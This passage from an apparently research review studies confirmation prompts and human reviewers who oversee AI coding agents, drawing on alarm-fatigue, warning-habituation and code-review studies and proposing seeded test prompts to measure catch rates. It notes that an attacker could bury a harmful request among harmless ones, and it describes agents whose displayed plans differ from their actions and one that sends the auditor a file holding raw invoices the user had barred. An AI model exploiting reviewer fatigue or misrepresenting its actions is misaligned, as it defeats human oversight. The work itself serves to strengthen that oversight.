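The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything also matters. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session. Scaling Turan's whole curve down to that level doesn't change the best policy, but switching to it from full escalation then raises the share of dangers caught from only about 7% to 10%, instead of from 43% to 58%. When reviewers miss this many dangers, getting them to read the prompts matters more than finding the right number of prompts.

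The labels are one person's judgement. To see how far others might disagree, Turan had language models label the same actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. This suggests that whether an action is labelled risky depends heavily on the reviewer's tolerance for risk, but it can't show how much human reviewers would disagree.

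If prompts do wear reviewers down, an attacker could exploit this by burying a harmful request among many harmless ones.

The model is useful mainly as a reminder that a needless prompt can do harm beyond the seconds it takes to answer. The location of the peak for real reviewers is unknown, and the larger hospital study described earlier found no effect of recent needless alarms on response times.

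### Sorting actions by the harm they could do

An action that is likely to go slightly wrong can get the same score as one that has a small chance of going disastrously wrong. Designers can separate the two by sorting actions into tiers. Actions that are easy to undo run without a prompt, those that affect other people or are hard to reverse need approval, and the worst are always blocked.

Zhou and colleagues propose a version of this as future work, with mandatory checks on high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Their examples of serious errors include booking the wrong flight, emailing the wrong person and permanently deleting a file. The rule above supports this proposal, because a large enough L justifies a prompt even when p is tiny. A system can also avoid some prompts by lowering L. If it keeps a copy of every deleted file for a month, for example, most prompts about deletion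 become unnecessary.

Assigning actions to tiers is the hard part. Turan's set includes a command that forcibly deletes a folder of downloaded packages, which looks drastic but is harmless because the developer can download them again. It also includes installing a new package, which looks routine but was among the ambiguous cases. The tier therefore has to depend on what the action would affect, not just on the type of command. Sequences of actions are even harder to assign, because a system that judges each step separately could let an agent read a password, write it to a file and then publish the file.

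Users may not be the best people to decide which actions need confirmation. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants wanted more checks on important tasks such as planning a trip and fewer on filling a shopping cart, which they thought was easy, but the agents often failed at the shopping task. In Yan's study, participants who wrote their own rules stopped fewer unrequested actions than those who answered every prompt. Users know best what they could lose from an action, but the designer is better placed to know how often the agent gets it wrong.

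### Approving a plan

A person can also approve a plan once instead of approving each step. In the deleted-branches example, a plan that included "delete old branches from the team's server" would have shown the developer the misunderstanding in plain language before the agent acted. Zhou and colleagues argue that early errors often come from poorly communicated goals, which a plan can reveal. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, though perhaps often just to improve them.

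Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. In Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, the most common error was a mismatch between the agent's activity list and its actions. In one case, the list showed 4 July as the selected start date for a trip, while the screenshot showed 9 July. A plan also can't cover problems that come up later, such as a failed command that leads the agent to try something more drastic. Plan approval therefore works best when the system can detect departures from the plan and ask the person about them.

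### Timing checks by expected error

The checkpoint model that Zhou and colleagues tested, described earlier, places checks where they should save the most time. It saved 13.5% on average, but the saving depended on when the agent made its mistake. Intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Checks save more time on early mistakes because more of the later steps would otherwise build on them.

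Each check also took 38% less time than a check at the end, because participants had to consider only the most recent steps. Most participants (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

The simulated agents were much less reliable than a system behind a good filter. They got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, depending on the task, so they would complete only about a third of tasks without an error. If every step were 99.9% reliable, a ten-step task would go wrong about 1% of the time, and a schedule designed only to save time would probably keep only the final check. That is reasonable for a shopping cart, but a final check comes too late for an email the agent has already sent. Timed checkpoints can keep quality high on long tasks, but irreversible actions still need their own prompt.

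### Graded alarms

The methods described so far decide whether to show a prompt. Sorkin and colleagues suggested in 1988 that an alarm could also indicate how likely it was to be genuine. Such a "likelihood alarm" might use yellow for a possible problem and red for a probable one, so that people can focus on the red ones.

*Do we really need more stages?* tested this with 60 students who ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies while an alarm system reported on the quality of each container, and they could not check whether an alarm was right. Each group used one of four systems, all equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones.

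| System | Share of alerts that were genuine | How most people responded |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, low threshold | 43% | Answered some |
| Warning and alarm | 29% and 88% | Answered some warnings and nearly all alarms |
| Two warnings and alarm | 18%, 50% and 88% | Ignored nearly all of the lowest warnings, answered nearly all alarms |
| One alarm, high threshold | 69% | Answered all |

People distinguished real alarms from false ones better with the two-warning system than with the single low-threshold alarm. But they largely simplified the system by ignoring the lowest warnings, and half of them treated the middle warnings like alarms. The single high-threshold alarm did best. People using it missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself missed more than any other system.

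The experiment's settings show how this can happen. Out of 30 faulty containers, the low-threshold alarm would flag about 29 and the high-threshold alarm about 22. Someone who answers every high-threshold alarm therefore misses about eight faults, while someone who answers only 43% of the low-threshold alarms, without knowing which are genuine, misses about 17.

This is an argument for asking less often, but it depends on how bad each kind of error is. The students lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm. When 43% of alarms are genuine and the two errors are equally bad, ignoring every alarm is better than answering every one. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy would be to answer every low-threshold alarm, which would miss only about one fault. That would work only if reviewers kept answering, and the students did not.

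Developers can also read a command before deciding, whereas the students had only the alarm to go by. *Do we really need more stages?* cites earlier work in which graded alarms helped most when people couldn't easily check for themselves. But Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from an extra alert level in their cockpit experiments. For confirmation prompts, two visibly different levels may be worth trying, but further levels may only give people more to ignore.

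### What hospitals changed

Hospitals have tried to reduce needless alarms by changing when monitors sound. In 2014, staff in the 56-bed medical intensive care unit described in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* turned off the alarm sound for one common kind of irregular heartbeat. In 2016, they lowered the blood oxygen level that triggers an alarm from 90% to 88% and extended the delay before it sounds from 10 to 15 seconds. A delay prevents alarms for brief dips that correct themselves.

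Another approach removes the source of the alarms. *A Multimodal Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Non-ICU Telemetry Overutilization* (Al Janabi et al., 2026) describes a community hospital that made orders for continuous heart monitoring expire at noon on a patient's second day. Patients set off no alarms once they are off the monitor. Similarly, an agent that can't access the team's server needs no prompt about deleting branches there.

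These changes can remove many alarms. Fernandes and colleagues cite research in which delays cut false alarms by 25% to 67%, and a review in which total alarms fell by 18.5% to 89%. Leaving the adjustments to busy staff seems to achieve less. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* covers 337 patients with heart rate alarms, apparently from the same San Francisco units that Drew and colleagues studied. Staff adjusted the limits for only 51% of them, typically after about 18 hours and by a few beats per minute, and alarms did not become less frequent.

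Fewer alarms don't necessarily mean better responses. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) concluded from a pilot project that new default settings and staff training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021) reported a more encouraging result from an Iranian intensive care unit, where nurses attended workshops on preparing patients' skin for sensors, replacing electrodes daily, and setting alarm limits and delays.

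| | 100 hours before | 100 hours after |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 552 | 255 |
| True alarms, including technical faults | 142 | 267 |
| Effective responses | 270 | 245 |
| Effective responses as a share of all alarms | 38.9% | 46.9% |

False alarms fell by 54%, and the share of alarms that received an effective response rose. But the number of effective responses fell slightly, while true alarms nearly doubled. After the workshops, at least 22 true alarms must have gone without an effective response, because true alarms outnumbered all effective responses. The increase in true alarms also suggests that the two periods differed in some other way, perhaps because the later patients were sicker. The study had no comparison unit and did not measure what happened to the patients.

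*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that aimed to halve one type of oxygen alarm, from 14 to 7 per patient per hour, by changing limits and delays and trying a new sensor. The team also tracked how much of the time babies' blood oxygen stayed in the target range, in case the quieter settings hid a decline. This measure is closer to the alarms' purpose than an alarm count is, though it doesn't measure survival or injury. A team that removes prompts from an agent could likewise track how often it has to restore files or reverse changes.

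### Alarm limits in process control

Refineries and chemical plants have explicit limits on how many alarms an operator should get. The best-known come from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, first published in 1999 and now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the 1999 guidance set a goal of less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation, and described two as manageable and five as probably too many. For the first ten minutes after an upset, it described fewer than ten as manageable and more than 20 as hard to cope with. The International Society of Automation adopted similar values in its standard ISA-18.2.

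Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* says that these limits rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. The limits did not come from experiments on attention. Plants can meet them, though many don't. In a survey of 37 operator consoles, *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third achieved the goal for normal operation and about a quarter more stayed within the manageable range.

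Researchers at Louisiana State University later tested the limits on a pipeline simulator. Students responded as quickly at ten alarms per ten minutes as at one, but more slowly at 20. Professional operators then worked for an hour at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At the highest rate an alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so a backlog was inevitable. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) reports that response times differed significantly between rates of 25 and 30.

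Chemical Processing concludes that the official limits are conservative, but notes that the operators had no other duties in the test. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, which also found a difference at 20 alarms per ten minutes, recommends no more than one alarm a minute. The difficulty of each alarm also matters. Chemical Engineering's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* notes that an operator can deal with several stopped pumps in ten minutes, but perhaps only a few alarms an hour if each is complicated to diagnose.

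In an interview with Salerno and colleagues, one developer complained of clicking every ten seconds. That is 60 prompts per ten minutes, six times the rate that IChemE's *Lead Process Safety Metrics* gives as an example of an alarm flood. The comparison is imperfect because IChemE defines an alarm as a sign of a problem that requires the operator to act. Most permission prompts would not meet that definition, so a plant that followed it would remove them before counting its alarms.

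The simulator tests also measured when operators ran out of time, not when they stopped thinking. An overloaded operator visibly falls behind. A reviewer in the same position can clear any backlog by clicking "yes", so a queue that stays short doesn't prove that the rate of prompts is acceptable.

### Whether frequent prompts keep people informed

The main argument for keeping frequent prompts is that they let people follow what the system is doing. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) describes organisations that may have to cut alarms tenfold to meet the EEMUA recommendations, and that struggle to do so without losing operators' awareness of the plant. Similarly, a developer who approves every step sees which files the agent opens and what it tries next, and this context may help her recognise an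 odd command.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, participants who could check only at the end felt lost when something had gone wrong, and one said he didn't know which step to check. Letting people intervene whenever they like doesn't solve the problem either. In the preliminary study, six of eight participants said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take control of the agent.

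But people learn from prompts only if they read them, and Bainbridge made the same objection to logs. Extra prompts also make the important ones harder to pick out. In the earlier example of a clearing filter, 90 of 189 prompts, or 48%, were about real dangers. Adding 1,000 harmless prompts to keep the reviewer informed would reduce that share to about 8%.

Zhou and colleagues' results favour occasional checks that summarise recent work over approval of every step. A system can also inform people without asking them for a decision. When the medical intensive care unit turned off the alarm sound for irregular heartbeats, it kept a silent alert on the screen. Similarly, a coding agent can show a running list of its actions and ask for approval only for those that could do serious harm. People may ignore the list, but that doesn't get them into the habit of clicking "yes".

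A team could test the awareness argument by having some users approve every step while others see only the list and the serious prompts, then asking both groups to describe what the agent changed. If those who approved every step can't describe the changes any better, the extra prompts are not keeping them informed.

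## Designing the prompt and the reviewer's work

The developer who deleted the team's branches had to answer a confirmation prompt before anything happened. Such a prompt helps only if the person answering it reads the line that matters and can tell from it what will happen. A designer can make both more likely, but this usually takes more time or means refusing some harmless actions.

### How repetition weakens reading

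The usual explanation of habituation is that the brain compares what it sees with a stored model of what it has seen before and responds less when the two match. A dialog (an on-screen box that asks for a decision) matches the model because its layout, buttons and most of its wording never change. The one line that differs is easy to miss because the person recognises the box before reading it. Habituation can also spread to things that look alike, so people may half ignore a prompt the first time it appears if it looks like an everyday notification.

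For *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days as they viewed repeated security warnings. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and 20 others in four different forms, such as with a red background or an animation. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell with repetition. An eye tracker showed that participants' gaze settled on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, this number fell by about 0.3 with each repetition of an unchanged warning and by about 0.2 with each repetition of a varied one.

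Attention partly recovered overnight. The gaze count was 0.37 higher at the first viewing of a warning each day than at its last viewing the day before, a small effect of about 0.12 standard deviations. The paper gives 0.23, apparently from a formula meant for two separate groups. Changing the warnings did not increase the recovery.

The researchers also ran a field test, because looking at fewer points doesn't prove that people decide worse. For 15 weekdays, 102 students chose apps from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card. About half the students always saw the same warning design, and the rest saw one that kept changing.

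Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with the fixed design refused 55% and the group with the changing design refused 76%. Risky apps weren't rare enough to explain the decline, since they accounted for more than a third of the warnings. But some students may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter, because no app did any harm. The difference between the groups is better evidence than the decline, because the researchers assigned the designs at random. But it covers only risky apps, so it can't show whether the changing design also made people refuse more harmless ones.

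The changing design slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of a correct refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. If that continued, the group with the changing design would also have reached 55% after roughly 150 warnings, or about six weeks at their average of fewer than five a day. A developer who answers forty prompts every morning would reach 55% in four days if only the number of prompts mattered. Changing the look of a prompt takes the reviewer almost no time, but it can't make up for asking too often.

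### Drawing attention to the decisive line

A designer can also make it harder to approve an action without looking at the part that matters. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several ways of doing this on people who thought they were reviewing online games. In the first experiment, a dialog asked 2,277 of them to install a program and gave the publisher as either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros in place of the o's. In a smaller second experiment, a game asked for permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer.

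Some dialogs highlighted the decisive line and disabled the approval button for a few seconds. Others made people retype the line.

| Dialog | Fake publisher refused | Genuine publisher refused | Access to all files refused | Cookie refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 37% | 49% | 43% |
| Highlight, 5-second delay | 69% | 40% | 73% | 64% |
| Highlight, 10-second delay | not tested | not tested | 81% | 76% |
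| Retyping | 68% | 40% | 93% | 77% |

People who saw the ordinary dialog refused the fake publisher hardly more often than the genuine one. Their d′, the signal detection measure of how well people tell two things apart, was below 0.1. The five-second delay and retyping each raised it to about 0.7, while refusals of the genuine program rose by only three or four percentage points. Both changes therefore helped people tell the two apart, rather than only making them more reluctant to click.

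In the second experiment, the ten-second delay greatly increased refusals of the dangerous request, but it increased refusals of the harmless one just as much, and d′ stayed at about 0.2. Retyping again helped people tell the requests apart, but more than three-quarters refused a harmless cookie. These figures are rough because only about 30 to 40 people saw each combination of request and attention-forcing design. Still, they show why a designer who adds a delay also has to count refusals of safe actions.

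Attention alone also didn't stop everyone. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake publisher's name and installed the program anyway, 23 could later pick that name from a list. In pilot tests, people who noticed the odd name but went ahead often said they had antivirus software, so they were relying on an upstream filter.

The researchers therefore added a line to an ordinary dialog, warning that the program was too new for antivirus software to recognise. Refusals of the fake publisher rose from 39% to 57%, while refusals of the genuine one stayed about the same. By a rough calculation using both changes, the result could still be due to chance. The idea is still worth testing in prompts for AI agents, because a sentence about what the filter can't check is easy to add.

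These people saw each dialog once. To test the designs after habituation, the researchers paid another 872 people to answer as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. At first, "yes" was the only possible answer, and one line of the dialog counted the dialogs answered. Later, an instruction to press "no" to finish early replaced the count. With the ordinary dialog, 14% pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared, and 61% never did. With the attention-forcing designs, between 43% and 73% pressed it the first time.

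Retyping did best, but about a quarter of that group apparently copied out an instruction to press "no" and then pressed "yes". The test may also make these designs look more effective than they are, because people annoyed by the extra work had more reason to look for a way to avoid it.

The delay shrank with practice. One design required people to drag the mouse across the decisive line. The first attempt took a median of 37 seconds, but later ones took less than five. Even then, the requirement added three or four seconds to each dialog, or five to seven minutes over 100 prompts. Retyping took longest, so it suits rare actions such as deleting a production database.

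The benefit lasted through a few minutes of intense repetition, but that doesn't show whether it would last through a year of ordinary use. A follow-up paper, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), varied how often people saw a dialog. According to Vance and colleagues, when the dialog appeared more often, the share of people who immediately noticed a change fell to about a third. A design that forces attention therefore works best when the system uses it rarely.

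### What browser warnings add

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) uses browser data to measure how millions of people responded to real warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Firefox users clicked through fewer than a tenth of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and Chrome users clicked through about a fifth. When the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, Firefox users continued 33% of the time and Chrome users 70%. People do not ignore every warning, and their response varies a great deal with the type of warning and the browser.

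Design is only one possible reason for the gap. Firefox could permanently remember a decision to proceed, while Chrome could not at the time. Someone who visited the same badly configured site every day would therefore add one click-through to Firefox's count and dozens to Chrome's.

To separate these explanations, Google showed some Chrome users a near-copy of Firefox's warning. The share who clicked through fell from about 68% to 56%, which closed roughly a third of the gap between the browsers. A later Chrome redesign made the button for turning back prominent and hid the option to proceed behind a link. Many more people turned back, but Felt and colleagues (2015) acknowledged in *Improving SSL Warnings* that people still didn't understand the warning well.

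Making the safe choice prominent helps when proceeding is nearly always a mistake. It helps less when most prompts concern harmless actions, because people who don't understand the danger will refuse those too. Click-through rates have the same weakness as approval rates. Many sites that trigger identity warnings are just misconfigured, so a lower click-through rate doesn't by itself mean that people are better at spotting attacks.

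### Stating the consequence

Highlighting doesn't help if the decisive fact isn't in the prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an AI agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv" and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right, so the user can't see the problem without knowing what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

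Eighty volunteers each used one of four prompts for 12 decisions to approve or refuse such requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full history | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
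| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt stated the consequence in a sentence or two that connected the relevant steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. It didn't say whether this was allowed. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain, since the adjusted difference in unsafe approvals could be anything from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. People decided faster with this prompt than with the full history. For violations that depended on several steps, the consequence prompt did no better, perhaps because one statement was too compressed.

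By the same principle, the prompt about the shared branches could read "Delete 14 branches from the team's server, including 9 with colleagues' unfinished work". The developer can judge that without decoding a command. The program that runs the agent must establish those facts itself, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably describe it wrongly too. Hossain and colleagues' design uses a separate monitor to track where each file came from. The monitor detected 89% of violations in a separate test, so a reviewer who trusts its summaries completely would repeat its mistakes. The researchers therefore link each statement to the recorded events, but they haven't yet tested whether people catch a wrong summary.

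The better prompt took about 17 seconds longer to read than the short description, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many actions are dangerous. If a false rejection loses two minutes and a miss loses 200, as before, the extra catches save about 37 seconds per prompt when 1% of actions are dangerous, while the extra reading and false rejections take about 24 seconds. Behind a filter that leaves only 0.1% dangerous, the extra catches save only about four seconds and the added time stays the same, so the fuller prompt makes sense mainly for actions that could do much more damage. These estimates use rates from a study in which half the requests were unsafe. When dangerous actions are much rarer, people would probably refuse fewer requests, both safe and unsafe.

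### Notices, reminders and interruptions

Some systems warn people about an agent's output without asking them to approve a particular action. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared three such warnings among 303 people who used agents for tasks such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip. Each task contained a hidden problem.

Participants who saw a single notice at the start reported something wrong, or said they were unsure, 8.6% of the time. The rate was 20% with a small reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted participants when the output was suspicious. The reminder and the alert both apparently worked better than the notice, but the five-point difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance. The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes, roughly 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, which makes all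 the comparisons less certain.

The interrupting alert helped most where checking was easy. Detection rose from about 10% to 50% in a web search task and from 6% to 40% in a cover letter task. In the trip task and an email task, it rose from 8% or 9% to only 15%. An interruption makes reviewers stop, but they also need a quick way to find out what is wrong. A link to the relevant file or a comparison with the original request may help more than stronger wording.

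The warnings also had an unwelcome effect on trust. Participants who saw reminders or alerts but noticed no problem often said they trusted the agent more afterwards. One said the alerts had "improved my overall sense of safety". Every task contained a problem, so the study can't show how people would respond to alerts that were usually wrong. It was also too short for anyone to get used to them.

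For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) followed 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. In the second week, a browser tool marked answers that seemed overconfident, invented or otherwise doubtful, without interrupting the conversation. It flagged 44% of answers, mostly for minor concerns. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of the risks, but the researchers found no clear change in how they used the chatbot. Marks like these take little of the user's time and may keep people informed, but on this evidence a designer shouldn't count on them to stop a dangerous action.

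### Judging before seeing the filter's verdict

In a labelling design, the system can hide the filter's verdict until the reviewer has given her own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think?*, tested this idea with 199 people making decisions with an AI's help. One version made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others made them wait for it or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation immediately.

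Participants liked the most effective designs least. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last over months of use. A reviewer who expects to see the filter's answer a second later might learn to enter a quick "yes" and wait for that answer.

Hiding the verdict also removes information that can prevent false alarms, as it did in Cymek's open mammogram experiment. A designer can recover some of this benefit by revealing the verdict after the reviewer decides and asking her to look again if she disagrees with it, but second looks take time. A blocking design can't hide the verdict, because the reviewer knows that every command she sees has passed.

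### Training with failures

Training usually shows people how a system works, which may leave them thinking it never fails. Letting trainees see the automation fail can make them check it more later, as it did in the life-support simulation by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. That experiment had only 24 participants and didn't follow them over months of work with a reliable aid, when complacency would probably return.

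The training takes time, as does every additional check afterwards, and most of those checks will confirm that the aid was right. For a command filter, training should include the kinds of danger the filter misses, such as actions it wrongly treats as authorised by the user. Practising on crude examples, such as a command to erase a whole disk, teaches reviewers to catch what the filter would have caught anyway.

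Experiencing a failure may also change people's intentions. More than 90% of the participants who noticed a problem under Li and colleagues' two stronger warnings said they would be more careful in future. They said this minutes after being surprised, and nobody checked whether they were more careful later.

### Holding reviewers accountable

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people using an automated aid made fewer mistakes when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. They were less likely to miss problems that the aid hadn't flagged and less likely to follow its wrong advice.

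Reviewers have a reason to approve everything if their manager tracks how quickly they clear the queue, and a reason to refuse too much if they are blamed only for dangers they let through. Any measure of their accuracy therefore has to count false rejections. Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy also takes time, because someone has to check afterwards which decisions were right.

The experiment took place in a laboratory and doesn't show that the effect lasts. Accountability without feedback would probably fade, since reviewers would notice that nobody was checking. It may also leave the low-prevalence effect in place, as video recording did in the study mentioned earlier.

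### Adding a second person

A second reviewer helps most if she judges independently. Designers should hide the first reviewer's verdict from her and score each reviewer separately to limit the loafing described earlier.

Improving the prompt may be a better use of effort than adding a second reviewer. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people with the short description refused 45% of unsafe requests in about 16 seconds. Two such reviewers, working independently and each able to stop a request, would refuse about 70% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones, in about 33 seconds of total work. One person with the consequence prompt took the same time and refused 76% of unsafe requests and 14% of safe ones. The pair would refuse fewer unsafe requests if both reviewers missed the same ones, which is likely when the prompt leaves out the decisive fact.

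Having two reviewers makes more sense when they know different things. For example, a developer knows what she asked for, and the administrator of the shared server knows whose branches are on it.

### Shorter spells and rotation

A full-time reviewer could alternate half-hour spells with half-hour breaks, which restored the performance of Mackworth's clock watchers. Covering the queue without interruption would then take two people, though the cost falls if they do other useful work between spells. They shouldn't do that work while reviewing, given how badly people in the flight simulation monitored the gauges when they had other tasks.

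Breaks may reduce habituation less than they reduce the vigilance decrement. In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, the odds that a student refused a risky app were about twice as high after a day or more away from the warnings, but that estimate is uncertain. Refusals still declined overall for three weeks, despite nights and weekends off. Rotating people between two queues with identical prompts would probably help even less, since they would keep seeing the same box.

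Rotating reviewers also causes problems when the decision depends on context. A reviewer who takes over in the middle of an agent's task doesn't know what the user asked for or what the agent has already done, so she must read the history or guess. It is better to change reviewers between tasks, or to give the new reviewer a prompt that states the action's consequence. A developer supervising her own agent has nobody to hand over to. Her system can at least hold requests that aren't urgent and present them together when she reaches a natural pause, provided the batch is short and she still has to approve or reject each dangerous action separately.

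## Testing whether the confirmation step still catches anything

A team that has improved its prompts and shortened its review sessions still doesn't know how many dangerous actions its reviewers stop. The easiest evidence to get is what the system already logs, such as approvals, response times and comments.

### What the logs can show

Code review provides the largest record of this kind. A coding agent can submit its finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that a person approves, comments on or sends back. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on public projects. They sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most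 experienced, while comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The researchers think reflexive habituation fits this pattern best, but acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality.

Without such a measure, a rise in approvals could equally mean that the agents have improved or that reviewers are missing more faults. Suppose 72% of requests were faulty at first and reviewers held back all of them, approving the other 28%. Approvals would rise to about 42% if the agents improved until only 58% of requests were faulty, or if the code stayed the same and reviewers began to miss a fifth of the faults.

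The fall in comments doesn't settle the matter, because people have less to say about a request they approve. If approved requests drew no comments and the others drew as many as before, the rise in approvals would by itself cut comments by 20%. Some approved requests do get comments, so this overstates the effect, but the rise in approvals could still account for much of the 22% fall. It would also help explain why reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to have the largest fall in comments, which the researchers treat as evidence of habituation.

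In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' code rose, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But the same contrast would also appear if the agents had improved or if reviewers had learned which tasks to give them. A reviewer's experience predicted approvals better than the calendar date did, but experience grows over time, so the data can't separate the two cleanly.

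The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that is probably time in a queue, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading. Response times are useful mainly for finding approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the prompt. A slow response is much weaker evidence of careful checking, since people who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them took about as long as those working alone and still missed more defects.

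In a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined the wording of 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked for something concrete. None of the four measures declined significantly with experience. But reviewers comment only when they have something to say, so a reviewer who reads half the requests carefully and approves the rest unread could still write comments as good as before.

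The follow-up did find that individual reviewers' comments changed over time. Software converted each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a reviewer's earlier and later comments were further apart than two random halves of her comments (0.444 against 0.330). The researchers suggest using this distance to monitor habituation. However, comments from the same week often concern the same piece of work, so the early and late halves would differ more than random halves even if the reviewer stayed just as careful. The follow-up also used the same reviews as the first study, so the rise in approvals it found does not independently confirm the first study.

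To separate habituation from justified trust, someone has to know which requests were faulty.

### Planting test prompts

A seeded test prompt asks for confirmation of what looks like a dangerous action, but approving it does nothing. The team knows the prompt should be rejected, so it can count how often people approve it.

1. Collect dangerous actions that the filter lets through, from past incidents and deliberate attempts to fool it. Run each candidate through the filter privately, because a command that the filter would block tests the reviewer on something she will never see.
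2. Generate the seeds with the same program that writes the real prompts, and change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did in its test.
3. Before each session, choose at random which prompts to replace.
4. Count how many seeds the reviewers refuse and how many harmless prompts they refuse. People sometimes refuse an ordinary prompt for a good reason, so someone has to read a sample of those refusals.
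5. Calculate d′ and c. If reviewers refused no harmless prompts at all, the formulas give infinity. The usual fix, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also uses, is to count half a false alarm.
6. Compare the seeds from early and late in a session, and then repeat the test without the filter.

Testers can check whether reviewers still catch anything by moving the filter so that it runs after human review. They truthfully tell reviewers that nothing has checked the actions yet, and the filter then examines whatever the reviewers approve. This is safer than switching off a working filter, which would be reckless.

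Both arrangements should include the seeds that the filter would miss. If people catch fewer of them with the filter in front, the filter is weakening their checking, either because they trust it or because it makes dangers rare. The team also needs seeds of the kinds the filter blocks, in realistic proportions, to estimate h0, the unaided catch rate in the break-even condition, because an unaided reviewer would face those too.

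The team can also check whether d′ is a suitable measure. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes an experiment in which 31 airport screeners judged images under two instructions, to decide as usual and to decide more liberally. Prompt reviewers could similarly spend one session being more suspicious than usual. If c falls but d′ stays about the same, d′ is a reasonable measure of how well they can tell dangerous prompts from safe ones.

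### Twelve catches out of twenty

Suppose reviewers refuse 12 of 20 seeds and 8 of 200 harmless prompts. Their catch rate is 60% and their false alarm rate 4%, which gives a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 0.75.

With only 20 seeds, the true catch rate could be quite different. If p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of seeds and z = 1.96, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

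If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, the interval for their catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%. Behind a filter that catches 90% of dangerous actions, the filter and reviewers together would miss 6.1% of them at the lower end and 2.2% at the upper end. Even if the 4% false alarm rate were exact, d′ could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.5. The result rules out a reviewer who never reads anything, but it is too imprecise to certify the confirmation step.

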